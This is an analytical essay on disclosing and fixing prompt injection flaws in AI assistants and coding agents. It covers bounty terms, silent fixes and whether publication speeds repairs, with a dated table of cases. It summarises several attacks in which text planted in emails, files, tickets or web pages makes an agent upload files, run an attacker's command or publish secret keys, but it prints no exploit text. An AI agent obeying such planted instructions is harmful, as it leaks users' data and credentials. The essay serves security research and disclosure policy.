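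Whether researchers must stay silent to be paid is less clear than it used to be. When OpenAI opened its bounty programme in 2023, its rules required researchers to keep flaws confidential until its security team authorised disclosure (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI aimed to do so within 90 days (SiliconANGLE, 2023). TechTarget described the rule as a ban on publication and reported a common complaint that such terms deny researchers credit and let vendors patch in secret. Under the 2025 policy, OpenAI asks for silence only while it works on a fix, but bounties are subject to the programme's own rules.

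Anthropic limits safe harbour to research and disclosure that follow its policy, so a researcher who publishes early could lose a promise of legal protection worth far more than $100. Its terms don't state that the researcher would also lose the bounty. HackerOne, which hosts the programme, makes public recognition conditional on following its guidelines. Anthropic lets researchers report similar flaws to other companies, which matters when an injection works on several assistants.

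A vendor may also pay for a finding without recognising it as a security flaw. In 2026 OpenAI opened a separate safety bounty that covers, among other problems, prompt injections in which an attacker's text reliably hijacks someone's agent. OpenAI accepts these even if they don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. Kovacs reports that the programme follows the same rules as the security bounty, with some additions. But the credit promised in the 2025 policy applies to technical security vulnerabilities, so a researcher should ask which programme has taken the report and whether OpenAI will name the finder.

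Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty programme after invalid, AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers, according to Markovic's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Anthropic has kept its programme open but requires a working demonstration, and may close unproven AI-written reports as "Not Applicable".

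### Silent fixes on hosted services

OpenAI generally doesn't assign CVEs to flaws on its own servers, where customers have nothing to install. That is the usual argument for fixing a hosted service quietly. If vendors announced every server change, customers might also miss the few notices that required them to act. And because many injection fixes are partial, describing what the vendor blocked can show attackers what it left open. For example, an attacker who learns that Google's fix for Gemini was extra wording in its instructions knows to try rewording the attack.

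The best argument against silence is that a fix doesn't protect people whose secrets were already stolen. If an attacker used Guan's method to steal a secret key, the key keeps working after Anthropic changes its tool, until the owner replaces it. Without a notice from the vendor, the owner may never learn of the theft, since an attacker could change the title back to something harmless and delete the tool's comment, as Guan told Lyons.

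Customers also control parts of some services that look fully hosted. The Anthropic and Google tools run within GitHub's systems, but a project can stay on a specific version, and Guan said he knew some users were still on a vulnerable version. The Next Web points out that without a public identifier for a flaw, automated scanners won't flag it and security teams have nothing to track.

Fixing a flaw silently can also make it harder to notice if the fix fails. According to paddo, Anthropic changed Claude Code in November 2025 so that it no longer ran Git before the trust prompt, but Manifold found the same behaviour in June 2026. paddo read the changelog for the versions with the fixes and for every version since the June repair, and found no mention of the problem, so users had to learn about it from the researchers' articles. Claude Code is software that people install, so the usual excuse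 for a silent fix doesn't apply.

The Next Web attributes vendors' reluctance partly to the lack of an established framework for disclosing flaws in AI agents. That excuse is weaker now that AWS has described its injection flaws in an ordinary security bulletin, and by August 2026 Anthropic had assigned a CVE to a later injection flaw in Claude Code, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026).

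A vendor deciding whether to publish a notice should ask what its customers would do with it. If the fix is complete, everyone already has it and the vendor can tell from its logs that nobody used the flaw, a line in a public list of past fixes, with the researcher's name, is enough. Customers need a notice if they may have lost data, still run an old version or can reduce a remaining risk. By this test, Guan's findings in the Anthropic and Google tools warranted advisories.

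### Writing the acknowledgment

In its private reply, the vendor should tell the researcher whether the attack worked in its own tests, whether it accepts the attack as a vulnerability, what it will change and when, how much it will pay and why, whose names it will publish, and when the researcher may write about the attack. It should address each point separately, because a researcher who reads "Nice catch!" will reasonably assume that acceptance, a fix, payment, credit and permission to publish will all follow. If the vendor hasn't decided one of these points, it should give a date for the decision. If the report is a duplicate, the vendor should also say when the earlier report arrived, whether it came from outside the company, and whether it was accepted.

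Customers need a different text. Suppose the vendor of the accountant's mail assistant had accepted the report of 3 November and fixed the flaw three weeks later. Its public notice might read as follows, with invented names and dates:

> From 14 June to 24 November 2026, hidden text in an email could make the mail assistant send files from a connected company drive to an outside server. Maria Keller reported this on 3 November, and Tom Adeyemi reported it independently on 9 November. Since 24 November, the assistant has asked for approval before sending a file outside the company. Hidden text can still affect its summaries. Server logs from 1 September onward show no such transfers except the researchers' tests. Earlier logs no longer exist, so customers who connected a drive before September should replace any passwords or keys stored there.

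In the notice, the vendor admits that the underlying weakness remains, but doesn't reproduce the planted text or explain how Keller got past the filters. The vendor also states the limits of its log search, since "no evidence of misuse" means little if it kept only three months of records. It credits Adeyemi even if it pays the bounty only to Keller.

A vendor that doesn't consider the finding a vulnerability can still write most of this. Cursor could have told its users that the agent now waits for the trust prompt, that Manifold's report led to the change, and that it disagreed with Manifold about the severity. Users would have known to update, and Cursor would not have had to pay a bounty or concede the argument.

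## Whether publication led to faster fixes than private reports

Researchers who publish an unfixed flaw usually argue that publicity makes the vendor act. Whether the git.exe case counts for or against this argument depends on a disputed fix date. Cursor was telling customers which version to install within weeks of Mindgard's article, which seems to support the argument. But if Cursor fixed the flaw on 13 July 2026, it did so a day before the article, so the article can't have prompted the fix. Several other cases also depend on an uncertain date.

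### Three dates for each case

Time to fix is the number of days from the first private report to the date a working fix reached users. If the details became public before the fix, a second figure is the number of days from publication to the fix. If the flaw was still open when last tested, both figures are minimums. These open cases have to stay in the analysis, because dropping them makes vendors look faster than they are.

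Comparing the average time to fix for flaws that became public while open with the average for flaws that stayed private until the fix is biased against publication. A flaw that the vendor fixes in four days almost never becomes public first, so the quick fixes fall in the private group. If a flaw goes unanswered for 200 days before publication, all 200 days count toward the public group's average, although the flaw was not yet public during that time.

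A fairer method splits each case at the publication date. Private days run from r to f or p, whichever comes first. Public days run from p to f, or to the last test if the flaw is still open. For each period, add up the days across all cases and calculate:

fixes per month = number of fixes ÷ (total days ÷ 30)

In an invented example with three flaws, the vendor fixes the first after 10 days, while it is still private. The second is published after 90 days and fixed 30 days later. The third is published after 50 days and is still open 30 days later. Across all three, there is one fix in 150 private days, or 0.2 a month, and one in 60 public days, or 0.5 a month, so the fix rate is higher after publication. Comparing average times would suggest the opposite, because the flaw fixed privately took 10 days and the two published flaws average at least 100.

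### Quick and slow private fixes

Aim Labs, the research team of the firm that found EchoLeak, reported a prompt injection in Cursor on 7 July 2025. A message in a Slack channel could make the agent edit Cursor's tool settings and run an attacker's command before the user could reject the edit. Abu (2025) writes in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* that Cursor merged a patch into its main code the next day. CyberScoop's *Cursor's AI coding agent morphed 'into local shell' with one-line prompt attack* reports that an update that day included the patch, but the merge did not release it to users. They got the fix in version 1.3, which Check Point Research dates to 29 July, 22 days after Aim Labs reported the flaw.

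Check Point had reported a different Cursor flaw on 16 July, and Rehberger had reported the leak through diagrams on 30 June. Fixes for both also reached users on 29 July. The three fixes took 29, 22 and 13 days only because the reports arrived at different times before the same release, so they are closer to one observation of Cursor's release schedule than to three of how quickly it fixes flaws. Cursor's release notes didn't mention Check Point's flaw, so Check Point had to test the new version to learn that the flaw was gone.

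Google took about as long with Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent. The security firm Tracebit found that text in a project's files could make the agent silently run a command that stole the user's credentials. Williams (2025), in *Tracebit finds major vulnerability in Google Gemini CLI tool*, gives Tracebit's dates:

- On 27 June 2025, two days after Google released the tool, Tracebit reported the flaw, and Google gave it a low priority.
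- On 23 July, Google raised it to the highest priority and severity.
- On 25 July, Google released a patch.
- On 28 July, Tracebit published, as the two had agreed.

Google's security team told Tracebit that the tool's protection relies mainly on running it in an isolated environment, and that users who choose not to do this see a permanent red warning.

The fix took 28 days, but only the last two came after Google had recognised the report as urgent. Williams says only that the risk had become clearer. Several other people had independently found at least part of the flaw by then. The press had also reported the malicious prompt in Amazon Q on 23 July, and CyberScoop's *Researchers flag flaw in Google's AI coding assistant* mentions the two incidents together. The timing may be a coincidence, but publicity about one vendor's product could plausibly hurry another vendor, and the dates for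 a single flaw wouldn't show that effect.

Two flaws reported by Tenable took longer to fix. The first was the leak through Gemini's browsing tool, which Google fixed on 18 June 2025, 63 days after the report. Tenable records that Google classed it as an abuse risk on the second day and twice said in May that it had no news. Google assigned it a severity on 5 June, 13 days before the fix.

The second concerned an AI agent in Looker Studio, Google's tool for analysing business data. An attacker could build an agent with hidden instructions that sent out a victim's data when the victim chatted with it. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Cross-Tenant Data Sources Exfiltration through Conversational Analytics* dates the report to 3 June 2025 and Google's severity rating to 11 July. On 28 July Google said it had fixed the flaw but still had to address a possible bypass. On 11 August it was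 waiting to release the finished code, and in September it asked Tenable to publish on 1 October.

In all three Google cases, much of the delay came before Google assigned a high severity: 26 of 28 days for Tracebit, 50 of 63 for the browsing tool, and 38 of somewhere between 83 and 120 for Looker Studio. Once Google took a report seriously, it could fix the flaw privately within days or weeks. This fits Rehberger's August series, where the vendor's early handling of a report predicted the outcome better than the difficulty of the repair did.

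The security firm Aikido reported the shortest time to fix. Google used an AI agent to sort public tickets in Gemini CLI's code repository, and instructions in a ticket could make the agent publish secret keys. Daelman writes in *PromptPwnd* that Google patched this within four days of Aikido's report, but doesn't give the report's date. According to CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you*, Aikido withheld some of its evidence while it worked with other companies that had made the same mistake.

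In April 2026, after the four-day fix, Pillar Security found that it could still hijack ticket-sorting agents of this kind at Google, including the one for Gemini CLI. Lisichkin (2026), in *My Agentic Trust Issues*, explains that Google had kept an access token out of the agent's environment, but the agent could read the same token from a file on disk. Aikido had listed that token among the secrets the agent could reach, so Google may have kept it out of the environment because of Aikido's report.

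Pillar reported the flaw on 16 April. Google disabled the agents in several repositories the next day and released a fixed version of Gemini CLI on 24 April. Pillar's summary gives the patch time as two days, which matches neither date in its timeline. The wait was one day for the repositories where Google disabled the agents, and eight days for other projects that had copied Google's template and needed the new release.

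### Data theft through Claude's file interface

Anthropic quickly fixed one flaw that Rehberger reported privately but left another unfixed after publication. On 26 May 2025, he reported that planted text could make Claude Code leak data through networking commands. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, Anthropic quickly rated the flaw as high severity and reported a fix on 6 June, after 11 days. Rehberger didn't publish the flaw until August.

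The second report concerned Claude's tool for running code. By default, the tool could contact only a short list of approved sites, most of which distribute software packages. The list also included Anthropic's API, which accepts file uploads, so text planted by an attacker could make Claude upload a user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account.

According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger reported the leak to Anthropic through HackerOne on 25 October 2025. The report was closed an hour later as out of scope, on the grounds that it was a model safety issue. He published his findings but withheld the exact attack text. By 30 October Anthropic had told him that such leaks were in scope, that the report should not have been closed, and that there had been a "process hiccup". SecurityWeek also reports that Anthropic sent this message after he published.

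Anthropic reversed its decision within five days of the report. Publicity may have caused this, but Rehberger published so soon that nobody can tell whether Anthropic would have corrected the mistake anyway. A private appeal might also have worked, since Mindgard got its Cursor report reopened on the day it objected, without publishing anything.

The reversal did not bring a quick fix. On 12 January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an assistant that works on files on the user's computer. Two days later the security firm PromptArmor showed that a document with hidden text could make Cowork upload a user's loan papers by the same route. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes Rehberger's flaw as acknowledged but not fixed. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, linked to the demonstration on 14 January, 81 days after Rehberger reported the flaw and at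 least 76 days after Rehberger published it.

Anthropic had warned Cowork's users to keep sensitive files away from it and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor said it published because this was unreasonable to expect of people who aren't programmers. It doesn't mention reporting the problem privately. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict access to files. If that update blocked the attack, the second publication may have led to a fix when the first did not, perhaps because Cowork gave attackers much more to steal.

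The two reports don't show that private reporting works better with Anthropic. Anthropic only had to remove four commands from a list to fix the first flaw. For the second, Rehberger suggested restricting Claude's environment to the logged-in user's account, which is probably more work. More importantly, Anthropic accepted the first report at once, so Rehberger had no reason to publish it early.

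### The dated cases together

The table combines these cases with others from earlier sections. All are prompt injections except git.exe. Where a source gives only a month, the number of days is approximate.

| Case | Reported (r) | Fixed (f) | Published (p) | Private days | Public days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, image leak | 9 April 2023 | Partly, by 21 December 2023 | By 14 April 2023 | 5 | 251 |
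| Slack AI | 14 August 2024 | Soon after publication | 20 August 2024 | 6 | 1 (assumed) |
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | By June 2025 | 11 June 2025 | About 140 | 0 |
| Devin | 6 April 2025 | Open on 6 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | 122 | Unknown |
| Gemini, browsing tool | 16 April 2025 | 18 June 2025 | After the fix | 63 | 0 |
| Claude Code, networking commands | 26 May 2025 | 6 June 2025 | 11 August 2025 | 11 | 0 |
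| Looker Studio | 3 June 2025 | Between 25 August and 1 October 2025 | 1 October 2025 | About 100 | 0 |
| GeminiJack | May or June 2025 | November 2025 | 8 December 2025 | About 150 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI (Tracebit) | 27 June 2025 | 25 July 2025 | 28 July 2025 | 28 | 0 |
| Cursor (Aim Labs) | 7 July 2025 | 29 July 2025 | 1 August 2025 | 22 | 0 |
| Windsurf (Tenable) | 15 July 2025 | Open on 14 October 2025 | 14 October 2025 | 91 | Unknown |
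| Comet | 25 July 2025 | Partly, by 13 August 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 26 | Unknown |
| Claude, file interface | 25 October 2025 | Open on 14 January 2026 | By 30 October 2025 | 5 | 76 |
| Gemini CLI repository (Aikido) | Not given | Within 4 days | After the fix | 4 | 0 |
| Cursor, git.exe | 15 December 2025 | 13 July or August 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 210 or 211 | 0 or at least 18 |
| Gemini CLI (Pillar) | 16 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 | 5 May 2026 | 8 | 0 |

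If Cursor fixed git.exe in August, vendors fully fixed nine of the flaws while they were still private, in a median of 28 days. For the seven that became public while still open, the median is at least 91 days. As described above, this comparison is misleading. All the known days that the Devin and Windsurf flaws stayed open came before publication, as did 211 of the 229 or more days for git.exe.

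Splitting the cases at publication gives the following rates:

| Assumptions | Fixes while private | Fixes while public |
|---|---|---|
| Partial fixes don't count, git.exe fixed in August | 9 in 992 days (0.27 a month) | 2 in 346 days (0.17 a month) |
| Partial fixes don't count, git.exe fixed on 13 July | 10 in 991 days (0.30 a month) | 1 in 328 days (0.09 a month) |
| Partial fixes count, git.exe fixed in August | 10 in 985 days (0.30 a month) | 3 in 346 days (0.26 a month) |
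| As in the first row, but Devin, Windsurf and Comet all fixed the day after publication | 9 in 992 days (0.27 a month) | 5 in 349 days (0.43 a month) |

Moving the date of the git.exe fix by a few weeks roughly halves the public rate. The scenario in the fourth row reverses the result, and the table can't rule it out because its dates for those three products end at publication. ChatGPT accounts for about three quarters of the public days. Its count stops at OpenAI's first mitigation, although data could still leak through images in August 2025. Extending the count to that month would add about 590 public days without a full fix.

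There were too few fixes after publication to rank the two approaches by these rates. The rates also include only cases that someone chose to write about, usually a security firm with products to sell.

### Why more cases would not be enough

A longer table compiled in the same way would still be misleading, because vendors' behaviour affects which flaws are published before they are fixed. PromptArmor published after Slack had rejected its evidence, and Rehberger published the file leak after the report had been closed. The vendors of Devin, Windsurf and Cursor had stopped answering. A vendor that ignores a private report is likely to be slow after publication too, so fixes for published flaws would look slow even if publicity sped them up.

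The other two early publications had different causes. Brave published because it believed that Perplexity had fixed Comet. The ChatGPT leak became public because another researcher described it within five days of Rehberger's report to OpenAI. That makes it the closest case in the table to an accidental test of whether publicity speeds up fixes, and OpenAI took eight months to introduce a partial fix. Microsoft fixed the same leak in Bing Chat 68 days after a private report, sent one day before the one to OpenAI. But the companies and products differed, and the public description of the ChatGPT leak may also have hurried Microsoft.

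The prospect of publication can also speed up a fix, which makes the comparison harder. If a vendor knows a researcher's publication date and finishes the fix three days before it, the table counts the fix as private, although the deadline may have caused it. Project Zero's figures for conventional software suggest that this effect is large. Under its old rule, vendors fixed an average of about 2% of the remaining open flaws a day during the first 90 days, and about 11% a day in the 14-day grace period. Vendors got the grace period only if a patch was nearly ready, which explains part of the increase, but they were also under more time pressure by then.

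The git.exe fix may be another example. Mindgard told HackerOne on 1 June that it intended to publish, six weeks before the disputed fix of 13 July. Cursor could have heard of the plan from HackerOne or from a journalist asking for comment. If so, the plan to publish would have prompted the fix, rather than the article itself. Cursor has not explained why it made the change.

The fix date for a hosted product is often unclear. Google first called the Looker Studio flaw fixed after 55 days, but its messages could also support a time to fix of up to 120 days, when Tenable published. A researcher who tests once a month may date a fix up to a month late, and one who tests only one wording of an exploit may record a fix that never happened. The date can be uncertain even for installed software, as with git.exe.

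The date of the first report can mislead as well, since the vendor may already know about the flaw. In July 2026 Willison described a leak in which a web page made Claude spell out private details by following links. Anthropic closed it by stopping Claude from following links in pages it had fetched. The company refused to pay a bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally. Counting from the outside report would make Anthropic look faster than it was and credit the researcher with a fix that may already have been under way.

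### Evidence from larger samples

The best-known study of this question, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), predates AI assistants. It combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published software flaws, to see how disclosure affected the time vendors took to release a patch. It estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The journal version is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010).

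In studies of waiting times, a figure like 137% normally refers to an increase in the chance of a patch on any given day. If an unpatched flaw had a 2% chance of getting a patch tomorrow while private, it would have about a 4.7% chance once public. On this reading, the two estimates are consistent if private flaws waited about 50 days on average, because 50 divided by 2.37 is about 21, which is 29 days fewer.

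Arora and colleagues also found faster patches for severe flaws and for open-source software, and slower patches for flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. They thought CERT/CC's contacts with vendors and its analysis of the flaws might explain why the ones it handled were patched sooner. A coordinator may therefore speed up a fix even before the flaw becomes public.

CERT/CC's 45-day disclosure rule took effect in October 2000, so for privately reported flaws it received after that, the study compares immediate publication with publication on a known date a few weeks later. The results are weaker evidence about private reports with no deadline, where vendors have even less reason to hurry.

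*Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog Shape of Code, reanalysed data released by Arora and colleagues, which it describes as coming from the US National Vulnerability Database for 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, vendors patched flaws known only to them sooner than public ones. The post suggests that people tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and that vendors fixed those first. The post's model, which accounted for severity, year and type of vendor, estimated that patches for private flaws took 35% longer on average. A revised model put the figure at 63%.

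The blog's interpretation of the first model seems to be backwards. This type of model estimates how quickly patches arrive, so a positive coefficient means a shorter wait. Severity, open-source software and private disclosure all have positive coefficients in the blog's results. The results for severity and open-source software agree with what Arora and colleagues found. For a flaw of average severity, the printed coefficients imply that privately disclosed flaws got patches at 2.8 times the rate of publicly disclosed ones in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003.

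In the blog's model, private disclosure is associated with faster fixes in two of the three years, unless the blog coded private and public the opposite way from its description. The model therefore doesn't confirm the original study, but it is only weak evidence against it, because the blog describes the model's quality as very poor. Still, if the result can change direction between 2001 and 2003, the 137% estimate should not be applied to AI vendors two decades later as if it were a constant.

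A more recent study covers AI software, though not AI assistants. *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories* (Ayala and Garcia, 2025) draws on 6,427 reports from huntr, a bug bounty platform for open-source projects. Among AI flaws with a severity rating, 49.5% were still unfixed after disclosure, compared with 0.3% for flaws in other software. The first figure is more surprising because huntr also pays project maintainers to supply fixes.

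If the study is right, publication often fails to produce a fix. But it has no comparison group of flaws that stayed private, so it can't show whether publication helped. It also compares AI reports from September 2023 to February 2025 with other reports from September 2021 to September 2023, which gave the other projects more time to fix their flaws. A 99.7% fix rate is so high that it may partly reflect which reports the platform made public in the earlier period.

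The results are preliminary and come from one platform. The most common AI flaws in the sample were conventional, such as letting an attacker read files outside the intended folder. These flaws have well-known remedies, so the difficulty of fixing a language model can't explain most of the gap. Many open-source projects also lack the paid security staff that a company like Google can assign to an urgent report.

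### The conclusion that survives

There is no good evidence that vendors fixed prompt injection exploits faster after publication than after private reports alone. The cases with known dates show that vendors can act quickly without publication: Google, Cursor and Anthropic each fixed at least one injection within a month of a private report. But the vendors had accepted most of these reports quickly, and the researchers were free to publish later, so these cases do not show how fast vendors act without pressure.

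The narrower claim that the prospect of publication speeds up private fixes has better support. Project Zero's figures suggest it does, and the study by Arora and colleagues supports the related claim that vendors respond to disclosure. Both concern conventional software, where flaws could be patched. For prompt injections, a deadline probably helps when the vendor can close a specific route through which data leaks, but it does not always work, as Tenable found with Windsurf.

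Publication sometimes leads a vendor to reconsider a report it has rejected. Slack deployed a patch, and Anthropic accepted that leaks like Rehberger's were in scope, but users of Claude were still exposed eleven weeks later. The main reason to publish a rejected report is to warn users, because a faster fix is possible but uncertain.

Project Zero plans to shorten its deadlines in 2027 and 2028, which will provide a better test of their effect. The cuts apply to every vendor, whether or not that vendor has been slow. Comparing reports made shortly before and after each cut should show how much the deadline matters, although vendors may also be changing how they use AI to write patches. To learn the same about prompt injections, researchers would have to apply one fixed rule to all their reports and keep testing each product after they publish.
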